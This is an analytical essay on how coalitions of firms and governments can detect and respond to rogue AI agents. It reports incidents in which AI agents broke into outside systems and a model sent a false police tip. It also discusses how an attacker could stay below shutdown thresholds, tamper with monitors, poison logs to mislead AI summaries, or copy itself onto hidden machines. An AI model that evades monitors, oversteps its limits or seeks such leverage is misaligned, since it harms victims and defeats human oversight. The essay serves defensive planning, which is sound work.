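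The first table also relies on times that the companies chose to publish about their own conduct. The security firm CrowdStrike helped OpenAI validate its key findings, and METR and Redwood Research examined the agents' behaviour more than the speed of the response. The two companies' accounts agree on the end of the episode, including the credentials that linked the cases, and OpenAI's report includes several facts that reflect badly on it. That makes the account of long internal delays more believable than a favourable one would have been.

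### When the companies told others

A company can notify others late because it discovered the problem late or because it waited to tell them. Being more willing to talk would shorten only the second delay. OpenAI told Hugging Face nine days after the break-in began, but within hours of finding evidence that its agents were involved. It told JFrog about the first flaw ten days after the agents had used it, but only one day after its responders found the break-in. In both cases, most of the delay came before discovery.

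OpenAI took longer to deal with the smaller parties. As part of the Hugging Face attack, the agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts, each on a different service. They used two of the accounts to relay traffic or store data and only read from the other two. On 28 July, 15 days after the agents' last action at Hugging Face, OpenAI was still promising to notify the owners of affected services as its review continued. It gave no dates for the individual notices, so we can't tell how much of the delay was spent finding each account and how much was spent writing to its owner.

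Anthropic appears to have had a much longer gap. According to Security Arsenal (2026), a security vendor's blog, the company disclosed in September 2026 that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside organizations' systems in January, about eight months earlier. By the blog's count, this was the fourth such incident Anthropic has acknowledged. Anthropic might have told the organizations privately long before the public announcement, or it might have discovered the intrusion only when reviewing old records. Without knowing when its staff first knew, we can't conclude from the delay that the company kept quiet.

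## Ways to cut the delay and what each gives up

Each remedy for slow coordination shortens only some of the coalition's six steps. A rule that makes companies notify each other promptly, for example, saves time only after somebody has discovered the problem. The hypothetical coalition in the hospital case needed 76 hours. Removing the sharing step entirely would save 8 percent of that time, while removing authorisation would save 32 percent. Each saving also requires members to give something up, such as the right to refuse or the chance to catch a mistake.

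### Hubs and legal cover for sharing

An information-sharing centre collects warnings from the firms in one industry and passes them on. American banks have had one since 1999. National response teams do similar work for a whole country and also help victims. Both shorten the share step, because a hospital that belongs to one already has a number to call and an agreement about what the recipient may do with its logs. They can also shorten recognition if someone at the hub sees two weak clues together. The Conficker defenders had to use ICANN as an improvised hub, and its contact details were wrong. A standing body could have corrected them before the attack.

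A hub can connect only the reports its members send. In the hospital case, the supplier would have no particular reason to report one odd login. If a thousand members each reported 50 odd events a day and an analyst needed two minutes for each, the hub would need about 208 analysts working eight-hour days. So it would ask members to report only serious events, and all four clues in the hospital case might fall below that threshold.

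Sharing can also stall because a company's lawyers fear a lawsuit. In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces this fear. As MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* explains, the Act offers liability protection for voluntarily sharing threat indicators (signs of an attack, such as the addresses it comes from) and defensive measures. The hospital's lawyers might then approve in minutes what they would otherwise debate for hours. Addresses and malicious code fit the Act's terms easily, but a developer's record of its own agent's reasoning might not.

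Congress wrote the Act to last ten years, until 30 September 2025. It has since lapsed twice, once during the 2025 government shutdown, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). In September 2026 Congress extended it until 11 December in a stopgap funding bill. The House of Representatives' version of the annual defence bill would renew the Act through 2035, but a Senate vote to start debating the bill failed in July, 50 to 46. According to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech.

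The Act was therefore still in force in the first days of December, with about a week left. Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’* reports that Congress had not settled its spending totals, and The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* describes talks on another stopgap of about three months. The September stopgap included the Act, so a new one could too.

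A lapse would bring back the lawyers' doubts, possibly in the middle of an attack, though it wouldn't make sharing illegal. Even without a lapse, a company may hesitate to build its procedures on a law that could expire in a few weeks. *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December* (The IT Nerd, 2026) quotes Doc McConnell of the security firm Finite State, who called short-term renewals "counterproductive". The 35 business associations that asked Congress for the ten-year extension claim that the speed of sharing depends on the Act's legal certainty, but they have an interest in the protection. A count of the warnings that companies shared during the two lapses would be better evidence.

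Some of this remedy's drawbacks fall on people outside the coalition. A hospital's logs can contain patient details, and if the hospital is protected from lawsuits, patients may have less recourse when it shares too much. A hub also stores information about many members' weaknesses in one place. An attacker that got into it could read what the defenders know about the attack and see which members had not yet noticed anything.

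### Common definitions and duties to report

*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a workshop at NIST, the American standards institute, distinguishes sharing, a continuous exchange among companies, researchers and governments, from reporting, a formal notice to a designated authority that a particular event has happened. A duty to report shortens the wait between recognising an event and telling someone. A common definition of an incident can also shorten the recognise and decide steps. In RAND's exercises, the lack of a common definition slowed the European officials.

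On 16 October 2026, the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA (the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. It contains ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. (A recent executive order tells federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for AI.) The document defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set on the task or on human oversight. A near-miss is an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but didn't become one.

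The practices ask developers to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including parties that weren't its final target, and to share timelines and transcripts with those parties' responders. They also ask developers to send the government information about incidents and near-misses. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* notes that the practices don't create a new legal duty to report. Existing duties to report cyberattacks still apply. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* expects the practices to become the benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably, so ignoring them could become expensive even if Congress never acts.

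The definition is less useful in the first hours of an attack because it depends on the cause. If an outsider tricked the agent with planted instructions, the agencies treat its actions as instructed, and the event is not primarily a control incident. The supplier in the hospital case can see an odd login but can't tell whether an AI agent is behind it, let alone whether anybody instructed that agent. Finding out might require the developer's records. A definition based on effects, such as an agent running on a server without the owner's permission, would let the victim report sooner. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by the co-founder of a security company, adds that the October practices address developers, while most victims of this year's incidents weren't training or evaluating agents at the time.

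In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), the AI safety organisation Apollo Research described the difficulty of defining an incident. A definition that is too narrow misses real threats, one that is too wide creates unnecessary work, and a complicated one takes longer to apply while the attack continues. Under the proposal, developers would argue before release that a system is safe for national security, and any event that weakens a claim in that argument would count as an incident. The developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovery, and the agency could then coordinate an emergency containment. This ties the definition to claims the developer has already written down, but the victim might not know what those claims were.

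In October 2026 the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told AI developers that they must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and remedy any harm. It called disclosure a national security duty rather than a voluntary step. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that the task force, at its first formal meeting, assigned Emil Michael, who oversees research and engineering at the Department of War, to work out how companies should report incidents. But *US requires AI companies to report incidents* (UA.News) notes that the original report mentioned no penalties or way of checking compliance.

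A duty to report within 24 hours of discovery would have made little difference to one of the cases that prompted these demands. On 18 July an Anthropic model sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police. The company took 72 days to notice and told the police in early October, so even a perfectly enforced rule would have cut only a few days from a delay of more than ten weeks. OpenAI told Australia about another breach 84 days after it happened, but we don't know when OpenAI discovered it, so we can't say how much of that delay a reporting rule could have removed.

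Reporting can also make companies less candid. Hoefer observes that a useful report sets out what failed and what the engineers knew at the time, which a plaintiff or prosecutor would also want. A company might therefore have its lawyers review every draft, which would slow the sharing that the duty to report was supposed to speed up. One of the bills that House Republicans introduced in November would create an investigations board whose findings could not make anyone liable, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. This might encourage candour in later investigations, but the board would study major incidents only after they happened and could not enforce rules. Smaller developers would also find it harder to pay for keeping protected logs and writing careful reports.

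Even the channel for reporting an AI incident between states is new. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) describes how American officials announced plans for a US-China incident line for AI just before the September summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, which ended without a formal agreement on AI. Such a line would shorten the share step in a case like RAND's Robot Insurgency, where the players wanted China's rapid help to shut down networks, but it can't make the other government answer. After American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and Beijing declined the call. A government that uses the line also reveals that it has lost control of something, and the other side may suspect a trick.

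The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Measure | Legal force | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act | A law that protects voluntary sharing | In force until 11 December |
| Practices of 16 October | Voluntary | Published |
| White House demand for disclosure | A stated duty with no announced penalties | Michael's reporting process assigned in October |
| Reporting duty for AI incidents passed by Congress | None yet | A proposal |
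| US-China incident line | No formal agreement | Plans announced in September |

The entry on Congress is based partly on *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* (Thallam, 2026), which in mid-November still described a reporting regime as something Congress could create.

### Authority given in advance

Pre-delegated authority is permission, given before a crisis, to act without asking again once stated conditions are met. It can remove nearly all of the authorise step and much of the decide step, because members have already chosen the response. American stock exchanges, for example, stop trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7 percent in a day, and thousands of competing firms stop at once without a vote. The rule halted trading four times in March 2020.

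A threshold can also cause the event it is meant to contain. In January 2016 China introduced a similar rule that paused trading after a 5 percent fall and closed the market for the day after 7 percent. As prices approached the limit, investors hurried to sell before they lost the chance, which pushed prices down faster. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, and the regulator suspended the rule. In a defensive coalition, a hospital might hide signs of trouble as suspicion nears the level at which it knows the cloud company will disconnect it.

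OpenAI adopted a rule of this kind after the Hugging Face breach. Its monitors read the models' reasoning and actions, and the company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something worrying. The most serious alerts page people at any hour, who may then end the experiment. If the safety, security and research teams can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

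The new rule mostly shifts the burden of proof. Under it, the on-call staff who let the run continue on 27 June would have had to pause it unless they could show that the alert was false. The shutdown is only partly automatic because staff still have to trigger it. As of its August report, OpenAI was still building the system that would end a test automatically if nobody answered the page. It also planned to specify who may pause work, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart.

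Whether a rule like this is worthwhile depends on how many alarms are false. Let $p$ be the chance that an alarm is real, $L$ the damage per hour if it is, $t$ the hours it takes to get permission and $F$ the cost of a mistaken shutdown. Assume that asking for permission always reveals whether the alarm is real. Acting immediately is then better when

$$p\,L\,t > (1-p)\,F.$$

Suppose a real intrusion at the hospital does $50,000 of damage an hour, and a mistaken shutdown costs $200,000. If permission takes 24 hours, the cloud company should disconnect the hospital immediately whenever the chance of a real intrusion is above 14 percent. If permission takes one hour, it should do so only when the chance is above 80 percent. A coalition that can get permission quickly therefore has less need to arrange it in advance.

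Suppose there are 100 alarms and ten are real. The last row of the table follows OpenAI's approach and assumes that half an hour of checking clears 80 percent of the false alarms. The table leaves out the cost of shutting down during a real intrusion because it is the same under every rule.

| Rule | Mistaken shutdowns | Their cost | Damage while waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down immediately | 90 | $18 million | $0 | $18 million |
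| Wait 24 hours for permission | 0 | $0 | $12 million | $12 million |
| Check for 30 minutes, then shut down unless cleared | 18 | $3.6 million | $0.25 million | $3.85 million |

A short check does best here because it costs little and catches most mistakes. But this result depends on the staff never clearing a real alarm. If they wrongly clear one of the ten and the intrusion continues for 14 days, that mistake costs $16.8 million and makes the checking rule the most expensive of the three. Fourteen days is the time between OpenAI's decision on 27 June and the break-in at Hugging Face. So it matters that the rule requires a conclusive answer, and that staff under pressure to finish a test don't start accepting weaker ones.

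A narrower response also makes it easier to act early. If the cloud company can suspend one suspicious account at a cost of $20,000 instead of disconnecting the whole hospital, the 14 percent threshold falls below 2 percent. Japan's AI Safety Institute warns that an organisation that can't tell how far an AI incident extends may suspend its systems far more widely than necessary. Good logs and well-separated systems therefore lower the cost of a false alarm, as well as helping to detect a real attack.

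The October practices recommend pre-delegation inside a single organisation, through a written policy that sets out responses to defined scenarios and infrastructure that enforces it automatically. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, they also recommend that shutdown policies cover monitor failure and tampering. Otherwise, an attacker that could keep the monitor from detecting it would never trigger a shutdown.

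*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes a different kind of threshold. Developers would announce which dangerous capabilities they test for, what result would trigger a stronger response and what security measures would follow. They would repeat the tests at set intervals. This lets developers prepare a decision months ahead, but it can't detect an attack that starts between tests. A coalition would also need thresholds based on what an agent is doing.

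OpenAI could adopt its rule alone because pausing its own tests mostly hurts OpenAI. In the hospital case, the cloud company would decide on the shutdown, but much of the harm would fall on the hospital's patients. The hospital might agree to shutdowns in advance if the coalition promised to pay for mistaken ones and gave it a way to keep its intensive-care systems running. Negotiating this could take months, but it would happen before the attack.

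An attacker that learns the conditions can stay just below them. It could also meet them deliberately, for instance by faking an intrusion at a hospital it can't break into, so that the defenders shut the hospital down themselves. The allied generals of 1813 were harder to fool this way because Napoleon couldn't easily appear to be in front of all three armies at once, whereas software can send the same false signal to a thousand organisations.

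### Fast analysis and slow permission

Drexler's services can save time without taking decisions away from people. One AI system could watch the hospital's logs and another could compare them with the supplier's. Others could translate a warning for a foreign agency, or draft the legal request and the shutdown plan for a person to approve. These services shorten the detect, recognise and share steps, and they give decision-makers a draft plan to consider. Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct the attack on it in hours, which is the best evidence so far that the time saved can be large.

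The next table applies this to the hospital case. It assumes that AI services make the first three steps ten times as fast and halve the time for deciding. Pre-approval alone cuts the time for deciding to one hour and the time for authorising to zero.

| Hours | No change | AI services | Pre-approval | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 20 | 2 | 20 | 2 |
| Recognise | 10 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Share | 6 | 0.6 | 6 | 0.6 |
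| Decide | 12 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Authorise | 24 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Act | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 76 | 37.6 | 41 | 8.6 |

AI services alone cut the total by half, but authorisation then takes almost two-thirds of what remains. Even if the first three steps took no time, the coalition would still need 34 hours. The agents at Hugging Face went from running code to administrator-level access in under 13 hours. That wasn't necessarily a point of no return, but a coalition would need both AI services and pre-approval to stop a similar attack before that stage. Against the earlier example's unpredictable attacker, which needs 72 hours on average, the coalition's chance of winning rises from 35 percent to 59 percent with AI services, 57 percent with pre-approval and 89 percent with both.

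These figures are invented, and the real saving might be smaller. A monitor that flags only one harmless event in 100,000 still raises ten false alarms a day if it reads a million events daily. If each alarm takes half an hour to check, that uses five hours of staff time a day, and after several weeks of false alarms the staff may stop looking closely. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, which summarises a workshop with more than 400 participants, reports a further concern that automated attacks and agent failures may develop faster than human responders can react.

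A person who approves a plan based on an AI summary is relying on the summary to be accurate. An attacker could plant text in the hospital's logs that leads the AI service to blame a dismissed employee, and every member that relied on the summary would then make the same mistake. Under the October practices, operators should assume that a monitored agent's output may contain an attack on the monitor. People should also verify the key facts, and models from a different family should cross-check them. These checks take time. A person reading only one in a hundred of the 17,600 actions recovered at Hugging Face, at a minute each, would need about three hours.

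Dividing the work between machines and people preserves human choice only if people have enough time and independent information to disagree. A minister with ten minutes and one AI-written plan formally makes the decision, but probably could not catch an error in the plan. Drexler's idea of having competing systems propose plans and criticise each other's would help, provided the systems make different errors.

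### A defence that acts everywhere at once

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent customers' Windows computers an update meant to help its attack-detection software recognise a new technique. The software supplied 20 pieces of information, but the update mistakenly required it to read a twenty-first, and each computer that tried to do so crashed. Many crashed again every time they restarted, because the software ran in the most protected part of Windows and loaded early.

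CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then, Microsoft estimated, it had disabled about 8.5 million machines, including computers at airlines, hospitals and banks. Many couldn't receive the correction over the network, so staff had to delete the faulty file by hand. It took about ten days to get 99 percent of CrowdStrike's Windows installations working again.

These organisations had delegated authority to a trusted company, which acted quickly and did the same thing everywhere. But the process had no stage at which a mistake could affect a few machines before it affected all of them, so one mistake caused a widespread outage without any attack. CrowdStrike released new versions of its software in stages, but it sent this kind of update to everyone at once because threats change quickly. After the outage, it began releasing these updates in stages too and gave customers more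 control over when to install them.

If the company had sent the update to 1 percent of the affected machines first and waited, about 85,000 would have crashed. But waiting leaves the other 99 percent without protection a little longer. Suppose an update goes to 10 million computers, one update in 10,000 is faulty, and a faulty one does $500 of damage per computer. Sending every update to everyone immediately costs $500,000 per update on average, and trying it on 1 percent for an hour first reduces this to $5,000. Waiting is therefore worthwhile unless the hour's delay would cost more than $495,000, which it probably wouldn't on an ordinary day. During an attack that was taking over 100,000 computers an hour, the delay would cost $50 million, and the company should send the update to everyone immediately.

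A coalition could write this exception into its rules, limiting the fast route to confirmed attacks. But its staff would then skip the test when they were tired, hurried and unsure what was happening, which is when a faulty update is most likely. An attacker might also start a noisy attack to make the defenders skip the test. Keeping a quick way to undo the update would help with both problems. In May, CISA (2026) and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom gave similar advice in their guidance on AI agents. TinyFish quotes them as telling organisations to prioritise "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

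Shared software speeds up coordination because members see the same alerts in the same format and can install the same fix, but one fault can disable them all. If all ten members of a coalition use a product that has a one-in-50 chance of a serious fault in a year, all ten are hit in 2 percent of years. If five of them switch to an unrelated product with the same risk, all ten are hit in only 0.04 percent of years, but one half or the other is hit in almost 4 percent. Using two products is better if the remaining five members can keep the defence going, and worse if the coalition needs all ten.

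The same risk applies to the tools members use to communicate. When Representative Andy Ogles introduced one of the November bills, he cited a recent worldwide outage of Microsoft's Outlook email as evidence of how far the country depends on shared technology. If warnings, drafts and approvals all go through one email provider and that provider fails, the coalition loses its hub, its AI-written plans and its means of calling off a mistaken shutdown. A second channel costs little, but members have to practise using it, and any agreement that relies on it has to specify what each member may do if both channels fail.

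## Whether the advantage is decisive

Even if a coalition used the remedies above, an AI attacker would probably be ahead for the first hours or days. The coalition could overcome some early leads but not others.

Germany surprised France in May 1940 and the Soviet Union in June 1941. Both reacted slowly and lost whole armies. France signed an armistice after six weeks. The Soviet Union lost far more soldiers and land, but it had room to retreat, factories it could move east and millions more men to call up, and in 1945 its army took Berlin. Germany's advantage was decisive against France but not against the Soviet Union, largely because the Soviet Union had more left once it recovered from the surprise.

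After the breach, Hugging Face had to rebuild about a third of its infrastructure, but it still owned its servers and had cut off the agents' access. An attacker with a decisive lead might have copied itself onto so many hidden machines that nobody could find them all, or taken control of a power grid and threatened to wreck it if anyone interfered.

### What it costs to fight separately

The British engineer Frederick Lanchester published a model of combat in 1914 that puts a price on division. Each unit on one side knocks out enemy units at a constant rate. If $A$ and $D$ are the numbers of attackers and defenders, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are their rates, then

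$$\frac{dD}{dt} = -\alpha A, \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} = -\beta D.$$

From this, Watkins shows that two sides are equally strong, in the sense that they lose the same share of their forces in the same time, when $\alpha A^2 = \beta D^2$. A side's strength therefore rises with the square of its numbers but only in proportion to the quality of each unit, because a larger side both does more damage and spreads the damage it suffers over more units. Airminded's *The air strategist as business guru* (2006) calculates that, by this rule, an army of 500 could fight an army of 400 and then one of 300 on equal terms, although the two have 700 soldiers between them.

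Suppose a coalition with total strength $N$ consists of $k$ equal members, and the attacker fights them one at a time. Each member has strength $N/k$. Adding the squares gives $N^2/k$, so the coalition fights as if its strength were

$$\frac{N}{\sqrt{k}}.$$

Three defenders with 60 units each are as strong as a single force of 180 if they fight together, but only as strong as a force of about 104 if they fight one at a time. The table shows how two attackers would fare against them one at a time, assuming all units are equally effective.

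| Attacker's strength | After the first fight | After the second | After the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 53 | Loses, and the last defender has 28 left |
| 105 | 86 | 62 | Wins with 15 left |

If the three fought together, they would beat the attacker, whose strength is 105, and have a strength of 146 left. They could even lose one member completely and still win if the other two then joined up, because those two would have 120 between them against the attacker's remaining 86. The coalition therefore doesn't need perfect coordination, and a strong enough coalition doesn't need to coordinate at all. For example, twelve members that never help each other still win if their total strength is more than about 3.5 times the attacker's.

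These results depend on assumptions that often fail even in ordinary battles. Atkinson, Kress and MacKay list three: nobody wastes fire on targets that are already destroyed, each side can use all its forces from the start, and the loser fights until it has nothing left. The Dupuy Institute, which studies historical combat, adds that units must know where their opponents are and be able to switch targets after each kill. If both sides know only the enemy's general location, a different law applies, in which strengths add up. The attacker of 105 would then beat the first defender, have 45 left and lose to the second, so the coalition would be no worse off fighting separately.

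Historical evidence for the square law is weak. Lanchester thought it described modern weapons but not ancient ones. If he was right, numbers should have begun to matter more as weapons improved. But The Dupuy Institute compared battles from 1600 to 1900 with battles from 1904 to 1991 and found no significant change in the relationship between the sides' relative numbers and their relative losses. *Concentration and Asymmetry in Air Combat* finds that air campaigns don't follow the law either, and that outnumbered air defenders do better by spreading out and committing their aircraft sparingly.

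An intrusion differs from a battle in other ways, some of which help the attacker. The attacker can easily find the hospital, while the hospital may not know where the attacker is, so only the attacker can aim. The attacker can also replace lost copies between fights. If it fully restores itself each time, it needs a strength of just over 60 to beat all three defenders, instead of 104. But the first victim can warn the others how the attacker got in, and a defeated firm can return to the fight with clean machines. The model also leaves out the possibility of a flaw that all three share, which would let the attacker defeat them at once, however strong they were.

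An attacker might need a strength between 60 and 180, or might need only the shared flaw, depending on which of these effects dominates. The square law therefore can't predict the result of a real contest, but it shows that a coalition with a large enough advantage can win despite poor coordination.

### Drexler's argument for stability

Drexler thought the defenders could have such an advantage. He argued that a well-prepared world could coexist with superintelligent agents whose aims people don't share. His argument has these premises:

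1. Very capable AI services can exist before dangerous agents do, so defenders can prepare while nobody is opposing them.
2. Defenders can use those services to work out which attacks are possible and to build protection against them in advance.
3. Civilization as a whole can devote far greater resources to this than any one agent will have.
4. When a dangerous agent appears, the defenders will have AI of comparable ability, so the agent can't dominate any strategically important field.
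5. Defenders can watch physical resources closely enough to limit what an untrustworthy agent could do with them.

For the second premise, Drexler imagined teams of AI systems competing to design attacks and defences in simulations. The designers would make the simulated physics favour the attackers and give the defenders overwhelming numbers. They would then build the defences with more resources than the simulations required. He also pointed out that some operating systems already come with mathematical proofs of security, so skill at hacking might eventually be worth less. But such a proof covers only the software, so it can't stop an attacker from using a password that an employee gave away.

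The argument doesn't depend on solving the problem of giving an AI human values, because the defences would constrain hostile agents too. But it shows only what a prepared world could do. Drexler set aside questions about people's perceptions and interests, and acknowledged that his sketch left open how the world would become prepared. The questions he left out include whether firms and governments would agree to build the defences, and reaching that agreement accounts for most of a coalition's coordination costs.

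One objection is that defenders may not have access to models as capable as the attacker. Drexler himself accepted that private, fast-improving development tools could open wide gaps between the leading AI developer and everybody else. A rogue system from the leader could then be far ahead of anything the hospital uses. The leader would still have its own copy of the same model to use in defence, and other countries may not be far behind. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* reports that, by most assessments, China will match the new American models' hacking abilities in slightly less than a year, if it hasn't already. But the hospital is protected only if somebody lets it use a comparable model. Hugging Face couldn't get that help from the commercial models it tried first in July.

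Defenders may also adopt new tools slowly. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, points out that they have to keep their systems running, so they can't restart them every time a fix arrives. They often need approval to wipe an infected machine, hire staff or buy a new AI product, while attackers can use a new tool as soon as they have it. These delays matter for Drexler's third premise, which is about the resources civilization could mobilize. Those may be far more than it has in place when an attack begins. Lohn thinks AI might still speed up defenders more than attackers, because attackers are already fast and have less room to improve. For example, an organization could approve a line of products once and install each new version automatically.

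Preparation might also miss some methods of attack. Lohn imagines a superior defensive system that identifies and blocks a million likely methods, and an inferior attacker that thinks of only a thousand. If even one of the thousand is not among the million, the attacker has a way in. If the defenders have a 99.9 percent chance of anticipating each of the attacker's methods, there is still a 63 percent chance that they missed at least one. This assumes that the two sides' ideas are partly random. If the better system thinks of everything the worse one does, it blocks every attack. A real attack may also require several unexpected methods in a row, in which case its chance of success is lower than 63 percent.

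The July agents were not the superintelligent agents Drexler had in mind, so they don't disprove his first premise. But AI agents were already breaking into companies while most organizations had hardly begun to build the defences he described. His argument gives good reason to doubt that a rogue AI must win, but it is much weaker if the world prepares late.

### Copying the attacker's strategy

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano assumes that for anything an AI with hostile aims could do to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources could do something analogous and gain a similar amount of influence. If people and the AI systems working for them began with 90 percent of the world's resources, they could then expect to keep roughly 90 percent of the influence. The name comes from a proof that the second player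 has no sure way to win in some two-player games, such as tic-tac-toe. If one existed, the first player could make any opening move and then use the same method, because the extra move can't hurt.

Christiano told commenters that he meant this as an assumption one might make for the sake of argument. A coalition could fail to meet it even with all the necessary resources.

The coalition might copy the attacker's strategy too late. Suppose the coalition starts with nine times the attacker's resources, and the attacker finds an investment that doubles its own every month. If the coalition takes three months to agree to make the same investment, it is still ahead, nine to eight. After four months it trails, nine to 16. If both sides then grow at the same rate, the coalition keeps 36 percent of their combined resources instead of 90. Four separate strategies that each take a month to copy would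 have the same effect. That is still a large share, so the delay would weaken the coalition but not necessarily be decisive. But if the strategy were to seize something only one side can have, such as the only factory that makes a vital chip, the coalition could get nothing by arriving second.

The coalition's resources may also be too scattered. If a strategy requires buying a $20 billion factory, an attacker with $20 billion can do it alone. Ten members with $3 billion each have more money, but at least seven of them have to agree to buy the factory. Keeping plans secret may be difficult too. If each of 12 members has a 5 percent chance of leaking a plan, the plan has only a 54 percent chance of staying secret.

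People may also be unable to copy the attacker's strategy because, as Wei Dai pointed out in a comment on Christiano's post, it could be too complex or subtle for them to understand. Christiano answered that the AI working for people would know as much as the hostile one about which resources were useful, so people wouldn't have to work it out themselves. In a coalition, however, a dozen governments would all have to trust an AI's recommendation that none of their officials could check. Christiano added that people might give resources to a hostile AI because it seemed a good idea at the time. A coalition has more chances to make this mistake, since any member could make it without the others' consent.

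The assumption also concerns gaining influence, and a coalition that can copy an attack can't necessarily stop it. If the attacker disables a hospital's computers, the hospital gains little from being able to disable someone else's. Having the same tools protects the coalition only if defence takes reasonably few resources compared with attack.

### How the balance changes as both sides invest more

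The offence-defence balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending, which political scientists have often expressed as a ratio. For example, if an attacker must spend $3 million to defeat a defender who spends $1 million, the balance is three to one. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, objected that this ratio may change when both sides spend more. They modelled the attacker's expected success as a function $F(A, D)$ of the attacker's investment $A$ and the defender's investment $D$, and studied how it changes as both investments grow.

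They illustrate the idea with a country that builds a wall along its border. A wall that covers half the border is little use because the attacker can go around it, but paying for the other half closes the gap, so doubling the investment more than doubles the protection. They think France might have done notably better in 1940 if both sides had had twice the resources, because cost was one reason France hadn't extended the fortified Maginot Line along the Belgian border.

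Garfinkel and Dafoe concluded that growing investment often helps the attacker at first and the defender later. At low levels, extra effort helps the attacker find places the defender hasn't covered, but few such places remain once the defender has covered nearly everything. They apply this to software in a shorter account in War on the Rocks. If both sides get better at finding flaws, the attacker will at first find more that the defender has missed, but eventually the defender will find them all.

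Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each side independently has the same chance of finding any given one. The middle column of the table gives the average number of flaws that the attacker has found and the defenders haven't fixed, assuming every member installs every fix. The last column assumes that a typical member has installed only 80 percent of the fixes.

| Chance of finding a flaw | Usable flaws, all fixes installed | Usable flaws, 80% installed |
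|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9 |
| 50% | 25 | 30 |
| 90% | 9 | 25 |
| 99% | 1 | 21 |

Better flaw-finding AI eventually removes almost all the attacker's opportunities if members install every fix, but if they install only 80 percent, the attacker still has about 20 flaws to use even when the defenders have found practically every flaw. The slowest members can therefore keep the coalition from reaching the stage where more investment helps. A coalition that bought better AI without improving installation might spend a great deal for very little protection.

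*You don't understand the offense-defense balance, pt 1* argues that a technology doesn't necessarily favour offence or defence in itself. Its effect depends mostly on strategy and politics, and even a defensive technology such as missile defence can make war more likely. This matters less against a rogue AI if nobody can negotiate with it, but it still matters among the coalition's members. A system that lets one government quickly shut down data centres anywhere in the world might be an excellent defence against an AI and still look like a weapon to other governments.

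### What AI has changed so far

Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, collected nine standard arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that defenders do, and considered how AI might affect each. He also examined 48 features of cyber conflict listed by other scholars. He concluded that the field has too many aspects for a single answer, and called his assessments preliminary.

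One of the nine arguments for defenders is that attacks take time. An intruder usually has to study a network, get in, gain more access and move to other machines, and many of these stages depend on earlier ones. Speeding up most of them may not help much if one remains slow. If an attack has ten stages of a day each and AI shortens nine of them to an hour, the attack still takes 33 hours, 24 of them in the slow stage. That would still be fast enough to beat a coalition that needs 76 hours, as in the hospital case.

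The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) notes that cyberattacks played a fairly modest role when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, although many experts had expected them to be decisive. It attributes this partly to the months of planning and thousands of hours of work that sophisticated attacks require, and thinks capable enough AI could remove that obstacle. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, a paper for RAND, Sulmeyer (2026) says cyberattacks have rarely had broad, lasting effects because attackers couldn't confidently predict what their operations would do, were hindered by secrecy rules, and didn't have enough experts. He expects AI to help mainly with the shortage of experts, which he considers the most important of the three reasons.

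That shortage already seems to be easing. In an earlier RAND study, people who used AI for hacking tasks did not do significantly better than people without it. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) found that by April 2026 AI had made hacking abilities much more widely available, even to people without special expertise. In tests by the security company Irregular, cited in the online journal Just Security, leading models solved almost none of the expert-level hacking problems until mid-2025 but 60 percent by late autumn.

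A rogue AI would also have no government secrecy rules to follow, so the main obstacle left from Sulmeyer's three would be the difficulty of predicting an attack's effects. That difficulty could matter a great deal to an attacker that needs a decisive gain. If it wants to black out a region for months, it has to know how the grid's operators will respond and which equipment they can repair. It may have only one chance, and it can't rehearse on the real grid without giving itself away.

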